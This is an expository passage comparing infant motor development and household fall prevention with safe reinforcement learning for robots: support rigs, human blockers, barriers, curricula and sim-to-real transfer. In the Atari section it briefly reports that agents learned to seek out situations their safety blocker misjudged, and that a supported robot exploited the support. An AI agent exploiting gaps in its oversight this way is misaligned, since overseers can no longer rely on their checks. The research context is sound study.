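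The approach is most likely to fail when an infant starts to walk. In Adolph and colleagues' experiment, experienced crawlers could manage slopes of about 20 degrees on average, while novice walkers of the same age could manage only 12. A parent used to allowing 22 degrees would have to lower the limit by nearly half, just when the infant seems to be making progress. Parents' low opinion of their infants' judgement may be useful here, because it is about right for new walkers, though wrong for most experienced crawlers.

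### A robot arm that holds up a humanoid

Engineers who train humanoids on real hardware usually hang them from a fixed frame. The frame prevents damage but drags the robot about whenever it moves out of position. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, instead hung the small humanoid ToddlerBot from a robot arm. ToddlerBot walks on a treadmill, and four elastic ropes connect its shoulders to the end of the arm, where a sensor measures the forces on the ropes.

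When the robot pulls horizontally, the sensor registers the force and the arm moves with it, so the robot can sway and step without being yanked back. A program separately lowers the arm by 2 cm over 50,000 control steps, and by the end the ropes carry almost none of the robot's weight. If the robot's trunk tips too far or the horizontal force on the ropes gets too large, the system treats this as a failure and the arm lifts the robot to start again, so a person doesn't have to pick it up each time.

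The equipment also supplies the reward. A robot on a treadmill stays in roughly the same place, so its position doesn't show how fast it is walking. The treadmill therefore adjusts its speed to the robot's lean and the pull on the ropes, and the system uses the speed of the belt, $v$, as an estimate of walking speed. The reward is

$$r = e^{-100\,(v - v_{\text{target}})^2},$$

where $v_{\text{target}}$ is the speed the robot should reach, in metres per second. It is 1 when the two speeds match and falls to 0.37 when they differ by 0.1.

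Hu and colleagues first trained the robot's walking policy in 1,000 simulated versions of the robot and its surroundings, which differed in friction, damping and mass. The policy receives a list of numbers that describes the physics of each version. On the real robot, the researchers kept the policy fixed and let the algorithm adjust only this list, which presumably limits how strangely the robot can behave while it explores. After 20 minutes of this training, the robot walked about twice as fast as it had with the policy straight from simulation.

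The researchers then compared the gradual lowering with constant support, using three runs of each. With the arm always high, the reward rose very quickly in training because the robot exploited the support, but collapsed when they lowered the arm for the test. With the arm always low, the robot fell often at the start, so the algorithm had poor data and learned more slowly. An arm that followed the lowering schedule but stayed fixed horizontally dragged the robot back and also hindered learning.

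In a later test at a steady 0.15 metres per second, the vertical force on the ropes averaged 0.95 newtons, about 3% of the robot's weight, after training with gradually lowered support. It averaged 2.4 newtons after constant high support and 3.2 after constant low support. The robot trained with the least support depended on the ropes the most, probably because it had learned to walk less well. Three runs is a small sample, and the results for constant low support varied a lot. The ropes stayed on during the tests, so the results don't show how the robot would walk without them.

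In another task, the robot hung from the arm and had to learn to swing by moving its legs, without any training in simulation. During part of the training, the arm moved back and forth in time with the swing to make it larger. The robot learned faster this way than when the arm stayed still, and it kept its advantage after the help stopped. Hu and colleagues think the help allowed the algorithm to learn which states were worth reaching. Using the arm to disrupt the swing also worked better than keeping it still, though not as well as helping.

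Lowering the arm isn't quite scaffolding, because it follows a schedule regardless of the robot's skill, and a robot that learned slowly would lose its support anyway. An alternative would be to lower the arm only while failures stay rare and raise it again when they become common. That would also help when the robot starts moving in a new way and its old skill is a poor guide, as when an infant takes its first steps. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to design and tune the schedule by hand for this task.

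Their arm also can't hold a full-sized humanoid, so they suggest using an industrial arm or an overhead crane with force sensors. Either machine would make falls recoverable while the robot is attached, but the robot could practice only where the machine can follow.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

A person can also protect a learning agent by stopping individual actions. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this in *Trial without Error* (2017) with agents that learned to play Atari games. For about four hours, a person watched the agent and replaced any action that would have led to what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe in that game. The agent received a penalty each time. A second program, the blocker, then learned from these decisions and took over. It did the same job as a shield, but it learned what to block from human judgement, without a model of how the agent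 moves.

When the catastrophe was simple to recognise, this method prevented every one. An agent that received only penalties did worse, because it later forgot what it had learned about avoiding catastrophes. With more complicated catastrophes, the blocker reduced their number but didn't eliminate them. The agent came across situations that the blocker misjudged, and because these could bring reward, it learned to return to them. A blocker therefore has to be reliable even against an agent whose training tends to lead it to the blocker's mistakes.

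The human labour was the larger obstacle. Suppose the blocker needs $k$ examples of catastrophic actions, a fraction $\rho$ of the agent's actions are catastrophic, and a person needs $t$ seconds to check each action. The time required is

$$T = \frac{k\,t}{\rho}.$$

The rarer a catastrophe is, the longer a person has to watch to see enough examples of it. If each action takes a tenth of a second and one in 100 is catastrophic, seeing 1,000 examples would take under three hours. If one in 100,000 is catastrophic, it would take about 2,800 hours, or 69 working weeks of 40 hours. Staging failures, as Thananjeyan and colleagues allow, avoids much of the waiting, but only for failures that somebody has thought of.

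Another difficulty is that the person has to act before the dangerous action takes effect. A video game can be slowed down to allow this, but a falling robot can't. A caregiver has the same problem with a toddler, which is why being within reach matters so much. A caregiver does have one advantage over the blocker's human teacher, because nobody has to see a child fall down the stairs repeatedly to know to prevent it.

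### Relying on rescue

A learner that is always caught may also come to depend on the support, as ToddlerBot did when the arm stayed high. Hu and colleagues rewarded only speed, so leaning on the ropes did not in itself lower the robot's reward. A penalty for pulling on the ropes might have discouraged this even without lowering the arm.

Infants don't seem to learn to count on a spotter and become bolder as a result. In Adolph's repeated slope tests, they became more cautious over the weeks, although an experimenter was always there to catch them. Some experienced crawlers even began to avoid slopes they had crawled down successfully in earlier weeks.

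This is good evidence that a spotter doesn't make infants reckless overall, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. Everyday practice at crawling and walking was improving the infants' judgement during those weeks, so they might have become even more cautious without a spotter. They also spent little of their time on the laboratory slope, so the results are weak evidence about infants whose caregivers hover all day.

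Adolph and colleagues cite experiments in which infants became less wary of the deep side of the visual cliff after repeated encounters with it. One likely reason is that the glass over the drop removes the error. An infant who crawls onto it stays balanced and reaches the other side, so it learns, correctly, that this edge is safe. By contrast, an infant who steps onto a steep slope loses its balance before the spotter catches it, so it gets evidence of its mistake without being injured.

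If that explanation is right, a robot's protection should let it register each failure before preventing damage. Hu and colleagues' system does this by ending the attempt when the robot tips too far, then lifting it to start again. High ropes that keep the robot from ever tipping are more like the glass. Blocking an action also keeps the agent from seeing the result, so the designer has to teach the lesson another way, as Saunders and colleagues did with a penalty.

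Caregivers can come to rely on protection too. Drownings were more common than expected among Bangladeshi families who received playpens. Alonge and colleagues suggest that some of these families may have felt safer and taken more risks, although most of them rarely used the playpens. This is one possible explanation, and their data can't confirm it.

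## Homes, stair gates and simulators: safety built into the surroundings

A closed gate at the top of the stairs stops a toddler even when nobody is watching. It also works for novice walkers, who often can't tell a manageable drop from a dangerous one and make poor use of warnings. In the earlier staircase calculation, a gate that stays closed 90% of the time would prevent as many falls as a caregiver who catches the child 90% of the time. Engineers protect robots similarly, with simulators, padded test areas, tethers and speed limits.

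### Lower beds and softer floors

Some changes to a home make falls milder without preventing them. Beds are an obvious place to start, because Culasso and colleagues found that they accounted for 57% of the Italian children's falls from raised surfaces in the first year and 35% in the second. An 8 kg baby who rolls off a bed 50 cm high hits the floor with about 39 joules of energy, compared with 12 joules from a mattress 15 cm above the floor. Weber's experiments with foam rubber suggested that a soft floor also makes a skull fracture much less likely.

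Parents can also keep babies off high surfaces. *Simple preventive actions by parents linked to fewer child injuries*, a summary from NIHR, Britain's national health research institute, reports on babies who went to hospital after falling from furniture. The odds that their parents left them on raised surfaces were 5.6 times as high as for other babies. This suggests that many of these falls were avoidable, though some link is expected because a baby has to be on furniture to fall from it.

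### Toys, cradles and how much infants move

A room can also reduce falls by giving an infant less reason to walk, but the infant then gets less practice. In *Variations in Infants' Physical and Social Environments Shape Spontaneous Locomotion*, Hoch, Hospodar and colleagues (2024) watched 40 walking infants aged 12 to 22 months in a playroom. Each infant had four sessions of about eight minutes. Two sessions offered toys to push or roll, such as a doll's pushchair, a broom and a large ball, and two offered toys to manipulate by hand, such as a xylophone and a shape sorter. The caregiver either joined in or sat at the side filling in questionnaires. The table shows the share of time infants spent moving.

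| Toys | Playing alone | Playing with a caregiver |
|---|---|---|
| To push or roll | 47% | 45% |
| For the hands | 31% | 14% |

Every infant took part in all four sessions, in varying order, so the differences can't come from some infants being more active than others. At Cole and Adolph's rate of 40 falls per hour of movement, an hour with a caregiver would include about 18 falls with the push toys and 6 with the hand toys. This is a rough estimate, because holding on to a pushchair could make falls more or less likely.

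With the push toys, each extra month of walking experience went with about two percentage points more time in motion, but experience made no detectable difference with the hand toys.

In Tajikistan, families traditionally use a *gahvora*, a cradle in which they bind the baby on its back. A bound infant can't fall, but it can't practise crawling or walking either. Karasik, Adolph and colleagues of the NYU Action Lab examined how the practice relates to motor development in *Gahvora cradling in Tajikistan* (2023). An association can't show how much the cradle itself affects the age at which infants walk, because families who use it more may also differ in how they carry, feed and play with their babies. The experiments with daily stepping practice are better evidence that the chance to move affects when infants walk.

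### Window guards in New York

In 1976, New York City became the first US city to require window guards in apartments with young children. A guard or stop keeps the window from opening more than 4.5 inches (11 cm), too narrow for a child to fall through. *New York City Marks 50 Years of Window Safety* (New York City, 2026) reports that hundreds of children a year fell from windows before the rule and that 24 died in 1976. In 2025, four children fell, and all survived.

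The decline began quickly, with the city reporting a drop of more than 50% in less than three years. Chaudhary and colleagues cite reductions of up to 96% among children under five within ten years of the campaigns in New York and Boston. *New York City's window guard policy* (Toprani, Robinson and colleagues, 2018) cites 123 deaths from window falls between 1965 and 1969, or about 25 a year, so 1976 was not an unusually bad year after which deaths would have fallen anyway.

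The evidence for window guards is weakened by the lack of random assignment and by an education campaign, "Children Can't Fly", that the city was running at the same time. Air conditioning may also have kept more windows shut in later decades. But the falls that still happen suggest that guards work. Of the four in 2025, two involved badly installed devices and two involved windows with no device, so none of these children is known to have fallen past a properly installed guard.

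Despite the law, some windows still lack working guards. City inspectors issued more than 7,000 violations for missing or defective guards in the year to June 2025, and one- and two-family homes are exempt.

### Stair gates

The evidence for stair gates is less direct. *Risk and protective factors for falls on stairs in young children* (Kendrick, Zou and colleagues, 2015) compared 610 children under five who needed medical attention after falling on stairs with 2,658 other children of the same age and sex from the same areas. The odds of such a fall were 2.5 times as high in families without a gate, and 3.1 times as high in families who left one open, as in families who kept one closed. If gates caused the whole difference, keeping them closed would have prevented about 45% of the injuries.

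Parents who close gates may be more careful in other ways too. NIHR explains that the analysis allowed for the child's temperament, the parents' characteristics and deprivation, but that this kind of research can't prove cause and effect on its own. The study also doesn't show that an open gate is worse than none, because the two estimates' uncertainty ranges overlap. Testing an intervention would give stronger evidence. Kendrick and colleagues acknowledge that safety advice and free equipment lead more families to use gates, but that there is little evidence that these measures reduce injuries.

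A sturdy gate almost certainly stops a one-year-old when it is closed, but it is uncertain how often families close it. A gate that someone has to remember to close gives less protection than a guard fixed to a window.

### Baby walkers and borrowed speed

A baby walker is a seat in a wheeled frame that lets an infant who cannot yet walk push itself along at up to 1.2 metres per second. At that speed, the infant reaches a staircase 3 metres away in two and a half seconds. An infant who has just learned to walk, moving at half a metre per second, takes six. An adult moving at 1.5 metres per second could cover 9 metres in six seconds but less than 4 in two and a half. *Baby Walkers: A Dangerous Choice* states that most baby walker injuries happen while adults are watching, which is plausible given these distances.

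*Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States* (2018) estimates that US emergency departments treated about 231,000 children under 15 months for walker injuries from 1990 to 2014. Three-quarters of them had fallen down stairs in their walkers. A voluntary standard in 1997 called for walkers to be too wide for a standard doorway or to stop when a wheel went over the edge of a step. A mandatory standard with stricter requirements followed in 2010.

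Infant walker injuries fell from 20,650 in 1990 to 2,001 in 2014, mainly because fewer infants fell down stairs, according to Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Injuries Associated with Infant Walkers Still Sending Children to the Emergency Department* (2018). Injuries were 23% lower in the four years after the mandatory standard than in the four years before it. But about 94% of the total decline had happened by 2003, well before the standard, based on The Hospitalist's figure of 3,201 injuries that year.

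The earlier voluntary standard doesn't explain the whole decline in injuries either. Leduc and Maurice (2006), in *Testimony of the Institut national de santé publique du Québec*, note that injuries began to drop sharply after 1994, when stationary activity centres gave parents an alternative. Paediatricians were also campaigning against walkers, and the number in use fell by about 25%. But a 25% drop in use alone wouldn't produce an 85% drop in injuries, and a standard aimed at stairs should reduce stair falls most, as happened in the United States. The design changes probably helped, though nobody can say by how much.

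Canada went further and banned the sale, import and advertising of walkers in April 2004. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Injuries associated with baby walkers* reports that walkers accounted for 6.5% of all injuries treated at ages 5 to 14 months in a network of emergency departments in 1990. That share fell to 2.0% in 2002 and 1.2% in 2003, before the ban, and was 0.6% in 2004 and 0.8% in 2005, though records for the last two years were slightly incomplete. Because the share had already dropped by 40% in the year before the ban, the further drop can't be attributed to the law alone. Families could also keep using walkers they already owned.

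The Canadian records are more informative about why baby walkers are dangerous. The table shows how many of the injured children were admitted to hospital.

| What happened | Children | Admitted to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Fell down stairs or from another height in a walker | 1,730 | 8.2% |
| Fell on level ground in or from a walker | 145 | 3.4% |
| Pulled hot liquid down while in a walker | 29 | 41% |
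| Fell without a walker | 32,503 | 3.9% |

On level ground, a fall in a walker was no more likely to lead to admission than any other fall treated in hospital. The severe injuries came from hazards that infants could reach in the walker. For 427 of the stair falls, the records show why no barrier prevented them. A door was open in half of these, a gate was open in 29%, a gate failed in 11%, and there was no gate in the remaining 11%. These figures don't measure how well gates work, because nobody recorded how often a closed gate prevented a fall.

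Baby walkers carry these risks without seeming to help infants learn to walk. *Effect of Baby Walker Use on Developmental Status* describes several studies that found no difference in when infants walked, others that found delayed motor development and only one that found earlier walking. Small samples and a lack of randomisation make all these results unreliable.

### Simulators, pens and speed limits

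A catastrophe in a simulator does no real harm, so a robot can learn about catastrophes by causing them, which would be unacceptable anywhere else. Infants have no equivalent, because even in the best-protected home they practise with a body that can't be replaced.

Once a robot practises on real hardware, engineers have to limit the damage physically. They can surround it with padding, put it in a pen or hang it from a tether, as Hu and colleagues did with ToddlerBot. Unlike the shields that check a robot's actions, a pen works without a good estimate of how quickly the robot can stop, as long as its walls are strong enough. The 42 kg PM01 humanoid would hit a wall with 21 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and 189 joules at 3.

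A speed limit makes any barrier's job easier, because kinetic energy is

$$E_k = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2,$$

so halving the speed leaves a quarter of the energy. Braking distance shrinks by the same factor. For a wheeled robot this is excellent protection. A humanoid gains less, since most of the energy in its falls comes from its height. Toppling from a standstill, the PM01 releases up to 309 joules. Walking at 1 metre per second raises the total to 330, and slowing to half that speed would lower it only to 314, a reduction of about 5%. The speed limit still gives the robot more time to stop before an edge.

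Limits on torque, the turning force of a motor, have a similar drawback. A shoulder motor limited to 20 newton-metres can press with no more than 40 newtons at the end of a half-metre arm, unless the arm is already swinging. But a legged robot needs strong, fast steps to recover its balance, so a limit low enough to make its legs harmless could make it fall more often.

### Raising the difficulty with skill

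A *curriculum* is a series of tasks that get harder as the learner improves. In simulation, where failures do no damage, its main purpose is to speed up learning. On real hardware, it can also postpone the tasks in which a failure would do the most damage until the robot rarely fails.

Difficulty and danger don't have to rise together. A robot can learn to walk along a narrow strip painted on the floor, then along a plank of the same width at increasing heights. Suppose damage is proportional to the height $h$ of the drop, and the designers will accept the same average damage per attempt throughout. The acceptable failure rate $f$ is then

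$$f \le \frac{k}{h},$$

where $k$ is a constant that reflects how much damage they will accept. If they allow failures on 10% of attempts at 5 cm, the rule of three gives the number of clean attempts they would need before moving to each height.

| Height of plank | Acceptable failure rate | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 10% | 30 |
| 50 cm | 1% | 300 |
| 100 cm | 0.5% | 600 |

Real damage probably rises faster than height, since a robot may survive many small impacts but break in one large one. The later requirements should therefore be stricter still. The attempts at each height must also come from a fixed policy, or the earlier attempts are poor evidence about the current robot.

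Infants partly control how difficult their practice is, because they attempt harder things as their walking improves. But they also go to the stairs before they are ready, so a parent has to keep the gate closed and open it for supervised practice.

### Getting back to the start

In a simulator, robots also don't have to recover from their mistakes. Most RL algorithms assume a *reset*, which returns the agent to a starting state after each episode. On real hardware, a person often has to do this by picking the robot up and carrying it back. *Reset-free learning* is meant to work without this help.

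Moldovan and Abbeel addressed the underlying danger in 2012 by requiring an agent to explore only in ways that left it able to return. A later approach alternates between training two policies, one for attempting the task and one for returning the robot to where it started. If the estimated chance of a successful return drops too low, the second policy can take over before the robot reaches a state it can't leave. As with a safety critic, this works only if the estimate is right.

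For a humanoid, the most common reset is getting up after a fall. Even at the 90.5% recovery rate that Azulay and colleagues' policy achieved in simulation, a robot that fell 440 times while learning would need help about 42 times. A recovery rate of 99% would reduce this to about four.

A learner can't recover from some states. A robot can wedge itself under a shelf, drop the object it was learning to handle into a drain, or break a leg. Often the easiest remedy is to change the room so that the state can't occur, for example by boarding up the space under the shelf. Homes need similar changes because toddlers take little care to avoid getting stuck.

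### Dangers that the designers left out

A barrier protects against the danger its designers had in mind. The 1997 walker standard addressed stairs but not hot drinks or trailing kettle cords. Leduc and Maurice cite an Australian study in which 46% of walker injuries between 1986 and 2000 came from infants getting to things normally out of reach. They also worry that a walker that meets the standard gives parents a false sense of security. Similarly, a pen may keep a robot off the stairs but leave a power cable on the floor inside.

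A learner can also outgrow its protection. Three-quarters of the injured infants in the Canadian walker records were 7 to 10 months old, an age when parents may have prepared their home for a crawler but not for a child who can move fast and reach up to a stove. An infant who pulls up on furniture can reach some of the same dangers without a walker. A toddler who learns to climb can get over a stair gate and fall from the top of the gate instead of the top step. Similarly, a low wall that contains a shuffling robot may not contain it once it learns to jump. Engineers therefore need to check the barriers whenever the robot gains a skill, preferably before it uses that skill unsupervised.

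Simulators have the hardest version of this problem because a danger missing from the simulation leaves no trace in the results. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the chance per episode of a catastrophe that the simulator includes, and $p_{\text{out}}$ the chance of one that it leaves out. If the two are small, the real risk is roughly

$$p \approx p_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}.$$

A long run of clean simulated episodes is evidence that $p_{\text{in}}$ is small, but it isn't evidence about $p_{\text{out}}$. If the real building has a glass door that the robot's cameras miss and the simulator leaves out, running the simulator for longer won't reveal the danger. Somebody has to think of the door and add it to the simulator, or keep the robot away from it until it has been added.

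## Whether practice in protected settings carries over to new ground

Protection during learning is useful only if the learner can later manage without it. When Hu and colleagues lowered the arm that had been holding ToddlerBot up, the robot's reward dropped sharply. A robot that has only fallen in a simulator may also cope badly with a real floor. Infants, too, practise mostly on safe ground, yet after some months they can deal with slopes, gaps and narrow bridges unlike anything they meet at home. Developmental psychologists think this is because infants' practice is so varied, but experiments with robots have given conflicting results.

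### How infants practise

Cole and Adolph describe the natural walking of 69 infants aged 11 to 20 months. The infants walked in bouts that averaged about 8 steps, and a third to half of the bouts were one to three steps long. About 73% of bouts followed a curved path. Half of the bouts mixed forward steps with sideways or backward ones, and a quarter had no forward steps.

Infants don't seem to plan these bouts. After the first three steps, the chance of stopping at each further step stays at about 10%, however far the infant has already walked. The chance of taking another 20 steps is therefore always $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Most bouts have no obvious destination, and infants walk just as much in an empty room as in one full of toys designed to get them moving.

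Clumsiness alone doesn't explain this variety, because curved paths, mixed directions and very short bouts are as common nine months after the first steps as in the first week, although balance improves greatly in between. Infants' bodies and loads also keep changing. They grow in sudden bursts of up to 2 cm, and they carry something in a third of their bouts. Even a thin disposable nappy sets an infant's gait back by the equivalent of five weeks of walking experience.

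Infants who are experienced walkers adjust their gait before they reach an obstacle, even if they have never met one like it. Crowley, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants*, describe how they slow down and shorten their steps as they approach a slope. At a drop-off or a gap, they place one foot close to the edge so the other has less far to reach. Psychologists call these adjustments *prospective*, as opposed to *reactive* adjustments, which infants make only after they have stepped onto the slope and gravity is already pulling them down.

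None of this proves that varied practice makes infants adaptable. Researchers can't make some infants walk only in straight lines for months, so they have no comparison group. *Context-Specificity of Locomotor Learning Is Developed during Childhood* found that children who walked more variably carried more of what they had learned on a treadmill over to ordinary ground. This hints that variation may help, but younger children also walk more variably, so age could explain the link.

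### Soccer robots trained on infants' paths

Researchers can choose how a robot practises. In *Variety Wins*, Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues (2018) used the same simulator and much the same walking program as the later experiments on penalties for falling. They made an hour-long course by joining paths that 15 infants had walked during free play. As a robot followed the course, a learning algorithm adjusted 25 settings of its walking program. Other robots trained on straight lines, circles or squares, and some kept their original settings.

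Teams of eleven identically trained robots then played simulated soccer, with 1,000 matches between each pair of teams. The teams differed only in how they walked, because they all had the same kicking skills and tactics. Soccer is a demanding test of walking because players have to turn, sidestep and stop as the ball and the other players move.

| Training course | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
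| Infants' paths | 2,888 | 1,037 | 75 |
| Squares | 1,898 | 1,769 | 333 |
| Circles | 1,696 | 1,514 | 790 |
| Straight lines | 611 | 1,094 | 2,295 |
| No training | 0 | 400 | 3,600 |

The infant-trained team beat the straight-line team by an average of 2.74 goals, but the square-trained team by only 0.25. Walking in squares involves sharp turns and stops at corners, so much of the advantage over the straight-line team may come from practising a few movements that soccer requires.

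The infant course was also much longer than the others. The straight-line course, for example, had ten stretches of seven seconds, each followed by a two-second stop. A gait's score on a longer course depends less on luck, which could help the algorithm find a good gait regardless of the path's shape.

A second tournament avoided this problem by comparing five courses of equal length, each built from the paths of 15 other infants. The most successful team had trained on a course with many stops and relatively high variety in path shape, step direction and bout length. It won 3,420 of its 5,000 matches and lost 54. The least successful team had trained on a course with little variety in path shape or bout length. It won 912 matches and lost 3,169.

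These results are less certain than the thousands of matches make them look. Ossmy and colleagues report one set of final walking settings for each course. The matches show precisely which settings make the robot better at soccer, but not how much the settings would have varied if the robot had trained on the same course again. In the 2024 penalty simulations, Ossmy and colleagues did repeat the training many times, on five courses built in the same way, and the choice of training course made no significant difference to how well the robot walked on the other courses.

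### Training Cassie on one obstacle or many

A soccer field is flat, so those experiments couldn't show whether varied practice prepares a robot for new terrain. Crowley and colleagues tested this with a simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot. One neural network, trained only on flat ground, controlled the legs without any information about the terrain. A second network received the height of the ground in an area 1 metre wide and 1.5 metres long in front of the robot, and corrected the first network's commands.

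The obstacles were copied from those used with infants. The slopes were up to 90 degrees steep, the drop-offs up to 1.5 metres deep and the gaps up to 1 metre wide, while the bridges ranged in width from about 1 metre down to 2 cm. The researchers trained the second network on different sets of terrain and measured the training in *iterations*, or rounds of updates to the network.

| Training set | Terrain | Total iterations | Iterations per test obstacle |
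|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Flat ground, hills, ridges, blocks and stairs | 110,000 | 0 |
| Multi-test | All four test obstacles | 110,000 | 27,500 |
| Combined | Half standard terrain, half test obstacles | 110,000 | 13,750 |
| Single-test | One test obstacle | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Cassie then attempted each obstacle 5,050 times, 50 at each of 101 levels of difficulty. An infant can complete only a few dozen trials before getting tired or fussy.

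Training on a single obstacle gave the highest success rate on all four obstacles. Extra practice doesn't explain this, because the multi-test network had more practice on every obstacle. All the training sets did better than the blind controller on slopes and drop-offs, but the standard, multi-test and combined sets did no better than it on gaps. On bridges, none of those three reached 78% success even at the easiest setting, where the bridge was about a metre wide.

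The specialists also used different strategies. On slopes, the specialist began to brake at about 10 degrees, while the networks with broader training began at about 20. On very steep slopes, the specialist jumped.

Unlike experienced infants, Cassie hardly slowed down before an obstacle. Its average speed over the last two steps was about 0.83 metres per second at the lowest difficulty and 0.76 halfway up the scale. It did use information about the ground ahead to adjust where it put its feet. After broader training, its last step before a drop-off landed about 15 cm from the edge when the drop was negligible and about 8 cm away when the drop was larger.

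Cassie's success rate was high, but its behaviour wasn't always safe. The simulated robot jumped down high drop-offs, and Crowley and colleagues point out that a real Cassie would have needed repairs afterwards. Unlike experienced infants, it also didn't learn to refuse impossible obstacles.

### Why variety helped one robot and not the other

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly measured different things. Crowley and colleagues tested each specialist only on the obstacle it had trained on, so its success isn't evidence about new ground. Only the standard training set tests whether practice carries over, and it helped with slopes and drop-offs, which resemble hills and stairs, but not with gaps. The soccer results are similar because the infants' paths included the turns, sidesteps and stops that soccer requires. Both experiments suggest that practice helps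 when it includes something similar to the test, but neither shows that variety prepares a robot for something unlike anything in its training.

This doesn't explain why the multi-test network did worse than the specialists on obstacles it had practised more. One possible reason is that the obstacles require opposite responses. Slowing down helps on a steep slope or a narrow bridge, while speeding up helps clear a wide gap. A single network has to learn both and when to use each. Crowley and colleagues suggest this may take longer training or a larger network. The soccer robots had a simpler task, because they only had to tune a program that could already walk.

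The reward may also have discouraged Cassie from slowing down. On the test obstacles, the robot had a fixed command to walk at 0.8 metres per second, and it lost reward whenever its speed differed from this. Suppose a successful crossing is worth $V$ points, slowing down costs $c$ points, and slowing down raises the chance of success by $\Delta p$. Slowing down pays only if

$$\Delta p \times V > c.$$

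If a robot earns 100 points for a successful crossing and loses 10 points for slowing down, it will slow down only if doing so raises its chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. An infant at play has no commanded speed, but robot designers often set one, as Bohlinger and Peters did, and may unintentionally teach their robots not to approach hazards cautiously.

Crowley and colleagues propose that infants adapt better because they are "learning to learn", that is, learning how to gather information about the ground and use it to choose their next movement. This would explain how infants adjust so quickly when their bodies change. Cole and Adolph report that experienced infants wearing slippery shoes or heavy shoulder packs are immediately wary of slopes they would otherwise treat as safe. But the Cassie experiment didn't test this explanation, and a robot with a less restrictive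 reward might behave more like an infant.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would be to train the same kind of network on one, two or three of the four obstacles and then try it on an obstacle left out of training. There are 14 such training sets, so repeating each ten times would take 140 training runs. Every run should include the same total amount of practice. If variety itself helps, success on the new obstacle should rise with the number of obstacles in training, even though the robot practises each one less.

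The researchers could then repeat the experiment with larger networks, longer training and no commanded speed. If a larger network did as well as the specialists on the obstacles it had practised, the original network was probably too small. If removing the speed command made the robot slow down before obstacles, the reward was at least part of the problem. The robot should also be able to stop or turn back, and the researchers should record the force of each landing. Otherwise, they might conclude that varied practice helps when it has only taught the robot to survive jumps in a simulator.

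### Exploring with infant-like movements

Infants' movements are already varied before they can walk. López, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL*, tested whether RL agents learn better by exploring with similar movements. Many RL algorithms explore by adding random noise to each action. They usually use *white noise*, in which each disturbance is independent of the last. Much of it cancels out, so 100 independent nudges of 1 mm typically move a limb only about 10 mm. *Coloured noise* changes more gradually and pushes the limb in one direction for longer. Its power at frequency $f$ follows

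$$S(f) \propto f^{-\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is 0 for white noise and larger for smoother noise.

The researchers measured wrist and ankle movements in 19 videos of four infants lying on their backs at 8 to 30 weeks of age. Over this period, the infants' $\beta$ rose from about 0.7 to 0.9. The researchers gave the agents noise with the same gradual increase in $\beta$ during training and compared this with other kinds of noise on 12 simulated tasks, including balancing a pendulum, moving simulated bodies and navigating mazes. They used two RL algorithms and ran each combination ten times.

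The infant-like noise had the highest average score with both algorithms, but the gains were small. It was the best option in only one of the 24 combinations of task and algorithm. Its average score was higher than white noise's by 0.31 standard deviations with one algorithm and by only 0.01 with the other. A constant $\beta$ of 0.75 did almost as well with the first algorithm, so increasing $\beta$ gradually may add little.

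López and colleagues report that the infant-like noise beat white noise in 56% of paired runs, or about 134 out of 240, and that this result was statistically significant. Chance would usually give between 105 and 135 wins, so the evidence is borderline. They measured how quickly the agents learned but did not measure how safely they did so. Coloured noise carries an agent further from where it started, which helps in a maze but could send a robot down a staircase.

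### From the simulator to the real robot

For most walking robots, the hardest change is from the simulator to real hardware. Engineers prepare for the sim-to-real gap with a kind of varied practice called *domain randomisation*, which *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) ranks among the most widely used methods. They train the policy in many versions of the simulator, with different values for physical properties such as friction, mass and motor strength. If $p$ stands for one set of these values, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

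$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[J_r(\pi, p)\big],$$

where $J_r(\pi, p)$ is the expected total reward in that version. The hope is that the real robot will behave like one of the versions the policy has already met.

He and Xu (2026) conclude in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* that randomisation in training makes policies more robust but risks making them too conservative. A robot trained for both ice and carpet, for example, may shuffle on both. Hu and colleagues likewise warn that poorly chosen variation can produce a policy that either fails to adapt to the real world or is too cautious. Their own robot gained speed on real hardware, which shows that its randomised training had left a lot of room for improvement.

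Randomisation also can't prepare a policy for physics that the simulator leaves out. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* with TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall and weighing about 100 kg. They trained one group of policies with randomised friction, mass, motor properties, delays and pushes. These policies could walk on the laboratory's uneven and slippery floor, but they all fell on a soft gym mat 6 cm thick.

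Cha and colleagues explain the failure mathematically. Changing a simulator's settings $p$ has the same effect as adding a torque $\tau_{\text{DR}}(s; p)$ to the robot's joints, where $s$ is the robot's state. The difference between the simulator and the real robot is also equivalent to an added torque, $\tau_{\text{gap}}(s)$. Randomisation works only if some choice of $p$ makes the two torques similar. For example, if the simulator treats the joints as perfectly rigid, no choice of $p$ will make them springy.

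They therefore replaced most of the randomised settings with a small neural network that turns the robot's state into extra torques. The network is given new random weights at the start of each episode and is never trained, so the policy faces a different pattern of disturbance every time. On the gym mat, all the policies trained this way stayed upright. In a simulation with springs added to the joints, they walked at an average of 0.36 metres per second, less than half the commanded speed, while the policies trained with ordinary randomisation made no progress or collapsed.

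The hardware test was short, since a robot walking at 0.4 metres per second would cross the 2-metre mat in about five seconds. Ordinary randomisation might also have done better if it had included soft or uneven ground, although Cha and colleagues point out that simulators often can't change the softness of contacts during training. Independent replication would help, but He and Xu examined one claim about transfer from each of 185 papers and found that none had been independently replicated.

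Even the better policies were unreliable. In a simulation slightly outside the training conditions, they failed in 33 of 2,048 episodes of 20 seconds each, or about three times an hour, compared with about 19 for ordinary randomisation. If the robot's centre of mass is a little over half its height, each fall would release up to about 960 joules, more than 20 times as much as an infant's fall.

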